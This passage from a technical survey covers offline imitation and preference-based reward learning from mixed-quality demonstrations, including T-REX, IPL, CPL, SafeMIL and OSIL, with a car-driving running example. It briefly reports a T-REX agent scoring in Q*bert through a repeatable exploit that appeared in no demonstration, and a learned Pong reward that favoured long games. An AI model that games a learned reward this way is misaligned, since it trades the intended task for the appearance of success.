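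Convexity does not remove the objection of Jang and colleagues, because the second divergence still has no upper limit, however small $\kappa$ is.

From here the derivation follows SafeDICE. Let $d_C$ be the occupancy of the good and unlabelled trajectories combined. The objective is then equal to

$$(1-\kappa)\,D_{KL}(d\,\|\,d_C) - \mathbb{E}_d[\Psi(s,a)], \qquad \Psi = \log\frac{d_G}{d_C} - \kappa\log\frac{d_N}{d_C},$$

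and two classifiers supply the two ratios. In the paper's full pseudocode, these classifiers receive only the next state, so they judge where an action led instead of the action itself. Lagrangian duality turns the problem into one over Q-functions and policies:

$$\max_\pi\min_Q\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V^\pi(s_0)] + (1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{E}_{d_C}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\Psi-\mathcal{T}^\pi Q}{1-\kappa}\Big)\Big].$$

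ContraDICE replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the recorded action frequencies $\mu$. The best policy is then $\mu(a\mid s)\exp((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta)$, where the soft value $V(s)$ is the number that makes these probabilities sum to one. Weighted cloning on recorded actions produces this same policy, so ContraDICE avoids the mismatch in UNIQ.

### A surrogate with no minimum

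The exponential makes training unstable, especially when $\kappa$ is close to 1 and the division by $1-\kappa$ magnifies every error. Hoang and colleagues therefore use the inequality $e^t \ge 1+t$ to replace part of it with a straight line. Apart from a constant, the new objective is

$$\min_Q\; \tilde L(Q) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V(s_0)] - \mathbb{E}_{d_C}\big[\delta(s,a)\,\mathcal{T}Q(s,a)\big], \qquad \delta = \exp\Big(\frac{\Psi}{1-\kappa}\Big).$$

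The objective is convex in $Q$ and includes IQ-Learn's objective without the penalty as a special case. The paper requires both $\kappa = 0$ and a combined dataset identical to the good one, but $\kappa = 0$ is enough if the ratios are exact. The weight $\delta$ then equals $d_G/d_C$, which turns the average over the combined data into an average over the good data. The soft value still differs slightly because it includes the recorded action frequencies.

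However, a convex function need not have a minimum. Adding a constant $c$ to every Q-value adds $c$ to every soft value and $(1-\gamma)c$ to every implied reward, so the objective changes by

$$(1-\gamma)\,c\,\big(1-\mathbb{E}_{d_C}[\delta]\big).$$

Unless the mean weight is exactly 1, the learner can lower the objective forever by moving all Q-values up or down together. The definitions of $\Psi$ and $\delta$ determine the mean weight:

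$$\mathbb{E}_{d_C}[\delta] = \sum_{s,a} d_G^{\,1/(1-\kappa)}\,d_N^{\,-\kappa/(1-\kappa)} = \mathbb{E}_{d_N}\Big[\Big(\frac{d_G}{d_N}\Big)^{1/(1-\kappa)}\Big].$$

The ratio $d_G/d_N$ averages 1 over the bad data. For $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, the exponent is greater than 1, so the ratio raised to that power averages more than 1 unless good and bad behaviour are identical. In the amber-light example, the mean weight is 3.6 at $\kappa = 0.5$ and about 3 million at $\kappa = 0.9$. The surrogate therefore has no minimum whenever the two behaviours differ. Even a mean weight of 1 wouldn't guarantee a minimum, because the learner can also shift the Q-values of one state at a time. A minimum would require $\delta\,d_C$ to satisfy the flow constraint in every state.

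Hoang and colleagues add a penalty of $\frac12(\mathcal{T}Q)^2$, which they describe as a way to improve stability. The calculation shows that the method needs this penalty, which also determines what it learns. ContraDICE estimates $V$ with the loss from Extreme Q-learning and holds it fixed while updating $Q$. The term for the starting state contains only $V$, so it does not affect the update. With $x = Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')$, each step in the data contributes $-\delta x + \frac12x^2$, which is smallest at $x = \delta$.

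The practical algorithm moves each Q-value toward $\delta(s,a)+\gamma V(s')$. This is ordinary offline reinforcement learning with the reward $\delta$, which is fixed by the classifiers before Q-function training begins. If a third of the driving archive is bad and $\kappa = 0.5$, the rewards at the amber light are about 3.9 for braking, 8.3 for coasting and 0.04 for accelerating. After training, the inverse soft Bellman operator returns the same reward that the classifiers supplied.

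ContraDICE extracts the policy by weighting recorded actions by $\exp(Q/\beta)$ instead of $\exp((Q-V)/\beta)$. Both weightings give the same policy if its action probabilities can be set independently in each state, because the weights differ only by a factor that is constant within a state. A neural network can't fit each state independently, and $\exp(Q/\beta)$ gives more influence to states with high values. With $\beta = 1$, a state whose value is 5 higher gets about 150 times as much weight. This may be why Hoang and colleagues got better results with $\exp(Q/\beta)$, since good trajectories tend to visit high-value states.

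The manufacturer could try ContraDICE without good logs by using the archive in place of $D_G$. The policy would then stay close to the archive while moving away from the crash logs. At the same amber light, with a third of the archive bad and $\kappa = 0.5$, the policy would accelerate 6% of the time, compared with 32% for plain cloning of the archive and 0.4% for ContraDICE with real good logs.

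## Comparing trajectories in pairs: preference-based learning

The methods so far need someone to mark trajectories as good or bad. Preference-based methods instead learn from judgements about which of two trajectories is better. A reviewer at the car manufacturer might struggle to score a drive out of ten, but could watch two clips of the same junction and pick the better one. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, note that people find such comparisons much easier than assigning rewards or demonstrating near-optimal behaviour.

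### What a comparison adds

Comparisons can let a learner outperform the people whose behaviour it learns from. Suppose every logged driver brakes too late for a junction, some later than others. A policy that imitates them will also brake too late. If reviewers consistently prefer the drivers who brake earlier, the learner can infer that braking even earlier would be better, although no logged driver does so. It can also learn to brake too early, because the comparisons don't show how early is best.

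Comparisons also narrow down the reward. A single strict preference rules out a reward that is zero everywhere. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison excludes all the weights on one side of a plane. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) proves that if these planes are random, the set of candidate weights shrinks exponentially, so seven comparisons are enough to remove 99% of it. Real comparisons are less efficient because many repeat the same information.

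Shin and colleagues trained a simulated robot to perform a new behaviour entirely offline. Their recordings showed the robot moving between random points in a maze, and none contained a full lap. A person compared short clips and preferred counter-clockwise movement. The learned policy circled the maze indefinitely by combining pieces of many recordings.

### The Bradley–Terry model

People do not always choose the better trajectory, especially when two are close. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference in total reward. With $R(\tau) = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$,

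$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_1)}}{e^{R(\tau_1)}+e^{R(\tau_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(\tau_1)-R(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

If two drives have total rewards of 5 and 4, a reviewer picks the higher-reward drive 73% of the time. With totals of 5 and 2, this rises to 95%. Doubling every reward raises the 73% to 88%, so a larger reward scale represents a more consistent reviewer.

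To learn a reward, one chooses $r$ to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Writing $\tau^+$ for the preferred member of a pair and $\tau^-$ for the other, the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(R(\tau^+)-R(\tau^-)\big)\big].$$

This is a logistic regression on pairs. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step does not change the loss if the two trajectories are equally long. If their lengths differ, a positive constant favours the longer one, so most methods compare clips of equal length.

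### T-REX: a reward from ranked trajectories

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which trains a reward network with this loss and then runs reinforcement learning on the result. It starts from a short list of trajectories ranked from worst to best. To get enough training data, it cuts thousands of pairs of short clips from them and gives each clip the rank of its source. Some labels are wrong because a clip from a poor drive may show good driving.

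In the Atari tests, T-REX received 12 ranked games played by a partly trained agent. D-REX, which makes its own rankings, received ten unranked games from a different set. The table compares each method with the best game it received.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Best demonstration | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
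| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of the eight games. Its Q*bert score is weak evidence for the quality of the learned reward, which predicted true scores badly, because the agent had found a repeatable way to score points that appeared in no demonstration. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner.

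T-REX still works when a fair number of its labels are wrong. On the simulated robot Hopper, Brown and colleagues swapped neighbouring trajectories in the ranking and found that performance fell little until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order. They also collected comparisons from online workers, whose majority votes matched the true order between 63% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. With these labels, T-REX outperformed the demonstrator in five of eight games.

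### D-REX: rankings made with noise

D-REX removes the need for a human ranking. It trains a policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning, then runs that policy with a fraction $\epsilon$ of its actions replaced by random ones, varying $\epsilon$ between runs. It ranks each run above all runs with a larger $\epsilon$, then applies T-REX to the rankings.

Brown and colleagues also give a condition under which the final policy must beat the demonstrator. The demonstrator's return has to fall short of the optimum by more than

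$$\epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\delta$ is the largest error in the learned reward at any state and $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the final policy's behaviour is from optimal. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01, the second term is already 2. The guarantee therefore covers poor demonstrators and accurate rewards.

D-REX beat its best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, which were Hopper, Half-Cheetah and the six Atari successes in the table. On Hopper, however, GAIL scored 2,700 and D-REX scored 2,072.

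*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), a method for demonstrators of mixed skill, avoids both human rankings and added noise. It argues that in more complex domains, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases. In the driving archive, if most logged drivers run red lights, the cloned policy will too, and random actions will make the habit less regular. D-REX would then rank the runs with the most consistent red-light running highest. D-REX also has to run the noisy policies, which for a car requires a simulator.

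### Inverse Preference Learning: dropping the reward network

Offline versions of T-REX train a reward network and then a Q-function. IQ-Learn's correspondence between rewards and Q-functions makes the first network unnecessary. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, put the reward implied by the Q-function, $r_Q = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$, directly into the Bradley–Terry model:

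$$\min_Q \; -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau^+} r_Q - \sum_{\tau^-} r_Q\Big)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[r_Q^2].$$

$V$ must be the value of the best policy for that reward. Otherwise the implied rewards could match the reviewer's choices while the policy remained poor. The method, IPL, therefore alternates between improving $Q$ on the compared clips with $V$ held fixed and updating $V$ with an offline method such as Extreme Q-learning. Unlabelled trajectories help with the $V$ update and the penalty, although they aren't compared. Weighted cloning then gives the policy.

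The penalty is essential because the comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the reward. Adding 1 to every reward leaves the preference loss for equally long clips unchanged, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ it raises every Q-value by 100. Without the penalty, the Q-values can keep growing during training. Removing the penalty cut the score from 73.6 to 10.4 on one Hopper dataset and from 57.6 to 13.8 on a task in which a robot picks up a can.

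Hejna and Sadigh tested IPL on eight robot datasets, each with 100 or 500 human comparisons. On six of them, IPL matched or beat an explicit reward network trained as in T-REX but offline. The reward network still had the higher average score across all eight, 83.7 to 79.2, mainly because it did much better on one Hopper dataset. IPL's results varied less between training runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8 against 8.2. IPL used about 279,000 parameters, compared with 348,000 for the reward-network version and 2.9 million for a competing transformer-based method.

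A policy can score well on such benchmarks even when its reward is poor. Shin and colleagues replaced the true rewards in many standard offline datasets with zeros or a constant, and the trained policies did about as well as those trained on the true rewards, or better. In those datasets, the quality of the recorded trajectories mattered more than the reward.

### Contrastive Preference Learning: dropping the value function too

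Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, begin by questioning what people compare. Suppose the only reward is for reaching a destination, and two clips end before either car arrives. Both have a total reward of zero, so the model above predicts a coin toss, even if one car drove toward the destination and the other away from it. Hejna and colleagues assume that people judge regret, the amount by which each action falls short of the best available. Regret is the negative of the optimal advantage $A = Q - V$, so the model becomes

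$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau_1}\gamma^t A(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\tau_2}\gamma^t A(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

In the maximum-entropy setting the optimal policy is $\exp(Q - V)$, which means that $A(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s)$. Substituting this removes everything except the policy:

$$\min_\pi \; -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{\tau^+}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t) - \sum_{\tau^-}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\Big].$$

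CPL trains a policy by supervised learning, without a reward function, Q-function or reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation, widely used for language models, is the special case where the clips are one step long and start in the same state.

The two models of preference are closer than they look. If each action has only one outcome, the telescoping used for IQ-Learn gives, for a clip of $k$ steps,

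$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t A(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^k V(s_k) - V(s_0).$$

The regret model therefore scores a clip higher if it ends in a high-value state and lower if it starts in one. Suppose two ten-step clips start at the same junction, earn no reward, and end in states worth 5 and 3. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the regret model gives the first clip an 86% chance of being preferred, and the reward model gives it 50%. For complete trajectories from the same start, the final values are zero and the two models agree if both discount rewards.

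CPL avoids planning because the reviewer's preferences already reflect it. To prefer the first clip, the reviewer must know that its final position is better. In the main experiments, this knowledge came from an expert agent with a 100% success rate, whose Q-function generated the comparisons. The clips were 64 steps long and came from policies that succeeded about half the time on six simulated robot-arm tasks. With one comparison for every two clips, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When the policies used camera images instead, CPL performed about as well as a method with an explicit reward network on most tasks. It trained in 10.2 hours with 2.1 million parameters, while the other method took 16.5 hours and used 9.6 million.

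CPL had mixed results with real human comparisons. It scored 109.1 to the reward network's 88.6 on one Hopper dataset, but 48.3 to the network's 71.6 on a Walker dataset. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the person who labelled the Walker data followed fixed rules instead of judging regret. There were also too few human labels for CPL alone, so the researchers first trained a model to predict the person's choices between whole clips, then used it to label many more pairs.

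CPL provably finds the optimal policy given unlimited data that fit the regret model, but many policies may fit a limited dataset equally well. If reviewers compare only braking and coasting, and choose each half the time, a policy that does each half the time fits perfectly. A policy that brakes 10% of the time, coasts 10% and accelerates 80% fits just as well, because only the ratio of braking to coasting matters. CPL therefore reduces the weight on the losing clip. For example, if one policy gives the preferred and losing clips log-probabilities of −10 and −12, and another gives them −20 and −22, the ordinary loss is the same for both. Halving the losing clip's log-probability makes the differences −4 and −9, so the first policy, which makes the recorded actions more likely, has the lower loss.

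A variant of CPL measures each log-probability relative to a behaviour-cloned reference policy, to keep the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on this variant to learn safe policies.

### SPRINQL: grades in place of pairs

If the manufacturer can sort drivers into professionals, experienced customers and novices, it already has many comparisons. With 100 trajectories in each of three grades, 300 labels imply 30,000 pairs. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *SPRINQL*, use the grades without forming the pairs. They adapt the IQ-Learn objective to grades $1,\dots,N$ with occupancies $d_i$, where grade 1 is the expert set:

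$$\max_r\min_\pi \; \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{d_i}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[r] - H(\pi) - \lambda\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{d_i}\big[(r-\bar r)^2\big].$$

The weights $w_i$ sum to one, and both they and the reference reward $\bar r$ are higher for better grades. Completing the square, as LS-IQ does, shows that the terms for recorded behaviour pull each step's reward toward $\bar r + 1/(2\lambda)$, so in this respect SPRINQL is a graded version of SQIL.

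The reference reward complicates the move to Q-functions. In IQ-Learn's first two terms, a higher soft value always lowers the objective, so the softmax policy is the minimiser. With the reference reward, a higher soft value can also raise the objective by reducing the squared penalty. Hoang and colleagues expand the square and drop the part that causes this when $Q$ exceeds $\bar r$. For non-negative Q-values, the result is a lower bound on the original objective, and the softmax policy is again the minimiser. They report better scores than earlier offline methods and a high correlation between the learned and true rewards.

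SPRINQL still needs an expert set. It gives the lowest grade a non-negative weight, so novice trajectories count for less, but the policy is never pushed away from them as it would be in UNIQ. If crash logs were added as the bottom grade, they would get a lower reference reward, but the policy would still be trained to match them.

### Pairs made from crash logs

The manufacturer has no rankings or grades, but it could treat every unlabelled trajectory as better than every crash log. Fifty crash logs and 20,000 unlabelled trajectories would give a million pairs. If a fraction $\eta$ of the unlabelled trajectories is bad, the same fraction of the pairs compares bad driving with bad driving.

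Hoang and colleagues used IPL with such pairs as a baseline for UNIQ. They attribute its poor results to most pairs comparing two bad trajectories. This was true in two of their three mixtures, where 80% and 94% of the trajectories were bad. But IPL also did badly in the third, where 50% were bad.

One possible reply is that these pairs add noise but no bias. If the marked and unmarked bad trajectories are alike, each is equally likely to be the declared winner, so the errors cancel. A short calculation shows how far this is right. Let $p_U$, $p_N$ and $p_G$ be the frequencies of whole trajectories in the unlabelled, bad and good data. Trajectory $x$ beats $y$ with frequency $p_U(x)\,p_N(y)$ and loses to it with frequency $p_U(y)\,p_N(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model fits these results exactly with total rewards of

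$$R(\tau) = \log\frac{p_U(\tau)}{p_N(\tau)} = \log\Big(\eta + (1-\eta)\frac{p_G(\tau)}{p_N(\tau)}\Big),$$

up to a constant. This is the density ratio that a classifier would estimate. It rises with $p_G/p_N$ for every $\eta$ below 1, so the bad pairs leave the ranking intact. They do shrink the differences. Take the amber light again, with good drivers braking, coasting and accelerating at frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and bad drivers at 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75. Treating each choice as a one-step trajectory gives:

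| Bad share | Braking beats accelerating | Softmax policy: brake | Coast | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 33% | 66% | 1% |
| 1/3 | 85% | 33% | 61% | 6% |
| 4/5 | 63% | 33% | 47% | 20% |

Even with no bad pairs, the policy coasts twice as often as it brakes, although good drivers do the reverse. The reward measures how typical a choice is of good drivers relative to bad ones, not how good the choice is.

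The cancellation fails if the marked trajectories are not a representative sample of the bad ones, and crash logs rarely are. Suppose running red lights on empty roads makes up 20% of the archive but only 2% of the crash logs, because it seldom causes a crash. Ordinary driving makes up 70% of the archive and 50% of the crash logs. The ratios of archive share to crash-log share are 10 and 1.4, so the learned reward ranks running red lights above ordinary driving, and more data would only reinforce that ranking.

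In practice, the reward must also be able to represent the formula. With one good policy and one bad one, $\log(p_G/p_N)$ is a sum over steps, but with $\eta$ added inside the logarithm it no longer is. A network that scores single steps can then only approximate the right totals. There must also be enough distinct bad trajectories. A million pairs made from 50 crash logs contain only 50 different bad trajectories, which a large network can memorise.

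Even when all the conditions hold, the labels may be too noisy. If bad trajectories are paired at random, half of the bad pairs have the wrong winner, so a fraction $\eta/2$ of all labels is wrong. T-REX tolerated about 15% wrong labels on Hopper, which would correspond to $\eta = 30\%$. In the UNIQ tests, the error rates would have been 25%, 40% and 47%.

The manufacturer could avoid the false labels by collecting real comparisons, and it might not need many. Shin and colleagues train several reward networks on the labels collected so far and ask a person to compare the pair of recorded clips on which the networks disagree most. A reviewer could then spend time on clips of red-light running that the crash logs leave ambiguous.

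## Learning a cost from bad trajectories before learning a policy

Comparing crash logs with the archive can also train a cost, a number for how risky each step is. SafeMIL and OSIL, both by Burnwal and colleagues, learn this cost, then use it to decide how closely to imitate the archive.

### The case for a separate cost

An engineer can check a learned cost before any policy exists. The cost is probably useful if the highest-cost clips in the archive show cars running red lights, but not if they show icy roads. Learning a cost also turns one label for a whole trajectory into a cost for each step, so it can in principle separate the few bad seconds of a crash log from the rest.

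The other argument is that a prohibition carries over to new situations better than a penalty does. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) give an example in which a shortcut earns a reward of 10 and a detour earns 9, yet experts always take the detour. A ban on the shortcut explains this, and so does a penalty of 1.1, which lowers the shortcut's value to 8.9. If the detour's reward then drops to 8.8, an agent with the penalty takes the shortcut, while an agent with the ban still does not. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) adds that a penalty makes it unclear whether a demonstrator was avoiding the penalty or pursuing the main goal.

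SafeMIL and OSIL only partly separate goals from prohibitions, because they learn the cost from whatever distinguishes the bad trajectories. In SafeMIL's data for Swimmer, a simulated robot with a speed limit, bad trajectories had an average return of 210, compared with 129 for good ones. Penalising speed is correct there because speeding is the violation. But if drivers who crashed happened to make faster progress than others, the learned cost would penalise progress too.

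### SafeMIL: comparing bags of trajectories

Multiple instance learning is supervised learning with labels on groups of examples, called bags. A bag is positive if at least one example in it is positive, but the learner does not know which. One could treat a crash log as a bag of steps, at least one of which is bad. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) similarly treats trajectories as bags, but labels them with their returns, and the learner does not see the reward for each step.

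SafeMIL, which Burnwal and colleagues published at the AAAI 2026 conference, works one level higher. Its bags contain $K$ whole trajectories. A bag drawn from $D_N$ contains only bad ones. A bag drawn from $D_U$ counts as positive if it contains at least one good trajectory, which happens with probability

$$1-\eta^K.$$

If 90% of the archive is bad, this probability is 65% for $K=10$ and 99.9% for $K=64$.

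A network $\hat c(s,a)$ gives each step a cost between 0 and 1, and the score of a bag is the average discounted cost of its trajectories:

$$\text{Score}(B) = \frac1K\sum_{\tau\in B}\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t).$$

Training minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log\sigma(\text{Score}(B_N)-\text{Score}(B_U))$, which makes bad bags score higher than unlabelled bags. With $K=1$, this is the loss T-REX would use on pairs made from crash logs, with $-\hat c$ as the reward.

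In practice the bags contain clips of 5 or 10 steps. Some clips from crash logs show good driving, but Burnwal and colleagues argue that the effect of these clips averages out in a large bag.

### Testing the theorem

The SafeMIL paper states that if bad trajectories have "similar cost", a bad bag scores higher than an unlabelled one with probability $1-\eta^K$. In the proof, this is the probability of finding a good trajectory in the unlabelled bag. The result holds if every bad trajectory has exactly the same cost and every good one has a lower cost. A single good trajectory then lowers the unlabelled bag's average, and without one the two bags tie.

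Similar costs are not enough. One good trajectory shifts the average of a large bag very little, and ordinary variation among the bad ones can easily outweigh it. Suppose good trajectories cost 0, while the costs of bad ones follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50. With $\eta=0.9$, the probability that the bad bag scores higher is:

| Bag size | Theorem | With varying costs |
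|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 55% |
| 10 | 65% | 66% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 128 | over 99.99% | 93% |

The theorem underestimates how often the marked bag wins when bags are small, because it counts every comparison between two all-bad bags as a failure, although the marked bag wins half of them. For large bags it overestimates the win rate, because it assumes that one good trajectory decides the comparison.

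Large bags are likely to be ordered correctly only if the marked trajectories have a higher average cost than the archive. Suppose the marked crashes have an average cost of 80, because many involve one brief lapse, while the unmarked bad drivers habitually run lights and average 100. The archive then averages 90. As the bags grow, the probability of the right order falls toward zero, even though the theorem's figure rises toward one.

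The experiments avoided this problem by design. Burnwal and colleagues took all bad trajectories, marked and hidden, from the most costly quarter of the source data and the good ones from the least costly quarter. On one walking task, the average cost was 325 for the bad trajectories and 12 for the good ones. Even so, bag size had mixed effects: larger bags made the final policy safer on Swimmer, up to a point, but bags of 1 and 8 did slightly better than larger ones on the navigation task Point-Goal1.

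### What large bags teach the cost network

There is a better justification for bags than the theorem. As $K$ grows, each score approaches an average over its dataset, and the difference between the scores becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(d_N(s,a)-d_U(s,a)\big)\,\hat c(s,a).$$

The loss falls as this difference rises, so the best cost is 1 wherever $d_N > d_U$ and 0 wherever $d_N < d_U$. Under the mixture equation, $d_N-d_U = (1-\eta)(d_N-d_G)$, so the cost is 1 for exactly the steps that bad drivers take more often than good drivers, regardless of the bad share $\eta$. But with single trajectories, the learned values depend on $\eta$.

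At the amber light, with the same driver frequencies as in the example of pairs made from crash logs, accelerating is the only action that bad drivers take more often than good ones, so it gets a cost of 1 and the other actions get 0. Ordinary lane driving also gets 0 if drivers in the crash logs do slightly less of it than others, so not everything in a crash log is given a cost of 1. Icy roads still get a cost of 1 if they are more common in the crash logs.

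As with pairs, larger bags add no information about bad driving: the experiments drew bags of 128 clips from only 50 marked trajectories.

### From the cost to a policy

SafeMIL's policy comes from weighted behavioural cloning, with one weight per trajectory:

$$w(\tau) = \exp\Big(-\frac1\beta\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

With $\beta=0.5$, the value used in the experiments, each extra unit of cost divides the weight by 7.4. A ten-unit difference between two full drives would change their relative weight by a factor of about 500 million, so the policy would copy almost only the lowest-cost drives. Since costs are never negative, the formula also favours short drives over long ones.

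An alternative is to weight each step by $1-\hat c(s,a)$, which keeps the good parts of a bad drive. If a third of the archive is bad, the resulting policy brakes at the amber light 68% of the time, coasts 32% of the time and never accelerates. Burnwal and colleagues found that the two schemes performed about equally well on the two tasks where they compared them.

Neither scheme accounts for an action's later consequences. If a driver approaches a junction too fast and then runs the light, the step weights reduce imitation of running the light but not necessarily of approaching too fast.

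### OSIL: a cost with a value function

OSIL (Burnwal et al., AAMAS 2026) also accounts for later consequences. Its cost network has an encoder, which turns each step into a unit vector $z$, and a linear layer, which turns $z$ into a cost between 0 and 1.

A contrastive loss trains the encoder to give steps from the same short clip similar vectors. For steps $i$ and $j$ from one clip, with the setting used in the experiments, it is

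$$-\log\frac{\exp(10\,z_i\cdot z_j)}{\sum_k\exp(10\,z_i\cdot z_k)},$$

where $k$ runs over all steps in the training batch. Neighbouring steps then tend to get similar costs. This may blur the exact moment of a violation, but removing the loss led to less safe policies on every task except Swimmer.

The cost network also trains on the ranking loss, using single trajectories instead of bags. OSIL then learns a cost Q-function, the expected discounted cost of taking an action and following the policy afterward, by moving $Q_c(s,a)$ toward

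$$\hat c(s,a) + \gamma\,Q_c(s',\pi(s')).$$

The value of approaching the junction too fast is now high because of what happens afterwards. But the logs may not contain the policy's action $\pi(s')$, in which case its value is a guess.

Burnwal and colleagues compared the cost network's predicted totals for the archive's trajectories with the true totals. They report that the network recovered them on three of six tasks and partly recovered them on the other three. As with IQ-Learn's correlations, matching totals do not show that the costs of individual steps are right. The manufacturer has no true costs to compare with, so it would have to watch the clips.

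### Replacing the missing reward

A cost alone would teach a car to stay parked. OSIL therefore needs some measure of progress and takes it from the archive. Let $\pi_U$ be the policy that generated the archive, $J(\pi)$ the expected return, and $\epsilon$ the largest absolute advantage of any action under $\pi$. Burnwal and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_U) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\max_s D_{KL}\big(\pi_U(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)}.$$

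The proof starts from an identity that follows from telescoping the value function:

$$J(\pi_U)-J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d_U}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)\big].$$

The advantage averages to zero over the actions of $\pi$, so in any state its average over the actions of $\pi_U$ is at most $2\epsilon$ times the total variation distance between the two policies. That distance is at most the square root of the KL divergence.

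OSIL minimises the average over the archive because the maximum over states is hard to compute. It presents the average as an approximation, but the average also gives a valid bound. The identity already averages over the archive's states, and the average of square roots is never larger than the square root of the average, so the theorem still holds with $\mathbb{E}_{d_U}$ in place of the maximum. Minimising that average is the same as behavioural cloning of the archive.

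The bound holds for an archive of any quality, but it guarantees a good return only if the archive's return is good. OSIL's derivation also treats $J(\pi_U)$ as the maximum achievable return. If most logged drivers get lost, OSIL learns to avoid crashes but still gets lost. Burnwal and colleagues call the need for many high-return trajectories a key limitation.

The guarantee is also weak when the policy changes a lot. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\epsilon=1$, so no return can exceed 100. An average divergence of 0.01 allows the return to fall by 20, and one of 0.25 allows it to fall by 100. If the policy drops a recorded action entirely, the divergence is infinite. So if anyone in the archive accelerates at amber, a policy that never does has no guarantee.

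### A Lagrangian without a threshold

OSIL's stated problem is to imitate the archive while keeping the expected cost below a threshold $b$. A Lagrangian turns this into a single loss:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{d_U}[\log\pi(a\mid s)] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big].$$

The first term trains the policy to imitate the archive, and the second trains it to lower the cost. In the amber light example, if a third of the archive is bad and accelerating has a cost of 1, the policy accelerates 32% of the time at $\alpha=0$, 17% at $\alpha=1$ and 3% at $\alpha=10$. The rate never reaches zero, because the cloning loss would then be infinite.

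A standard Lagrangian method would raise $\alpha$ while the cost exceeds $b$ and lower it otherwise. OSIL instead sets

$$\alpha = \frac{\bar\alpha}{\text{mean of}\;\exp\big(Q_c(s_0,a_0)-Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big)},$$

where $a_0$ is the recorded action and $\bar\alpha$ a constant. If the policy's actions cost 1 more than the recorded ones, $\alpha$ is 2.7 times $\bar\alpha$. If they cost 1 less, it is 0.37 times $\bar\alpha$. The threshold $b$ has disappeared, so OSIL aims to be safer than the archive, not to meet a fixed safety standard. The adaptive rule did lead to lower costs than a fixed $\alpha$ in the tests, although the results were sensitive to $\bar\alpha$.

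### Inverse constraint learning: a cost from safe demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning uses safe expert demonstrations instead of bad trajectories. As *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, it combines these demonstrations with a known task reward to infer the constraint the experts were obeying. If a shortcut would earn more reward but no expert takes it, it is probably forbidden.

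The method alternates between two steps. It trains a policy to maximise the reward under the current constraint, then updates the constraint to penalise what this policy does and the experts don't:

$$\max_c\;\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[c(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{d_G}[c(s,a)].$$

This closely resembles SafeMIL's objective for large bags, which has $d_N$ in place of $d^\pi$ and $d_U$ in place of $d_G$. Inverse constraint learning generates its own suspected violations by pursuing the reward, while the manufacturer already has them in its crash logs. Generating them usually requires interacting with an environment, which is how existing algorithms collect samples, according to *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024).

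Many constraints can explain the same demonstrations. A constraint that forbids everything the experts did not do always fits them, but it is useless in new situations. The usual remedy, which Liu and colleagues describe, is to prefer the smallest constraint that explains the experts' detours.

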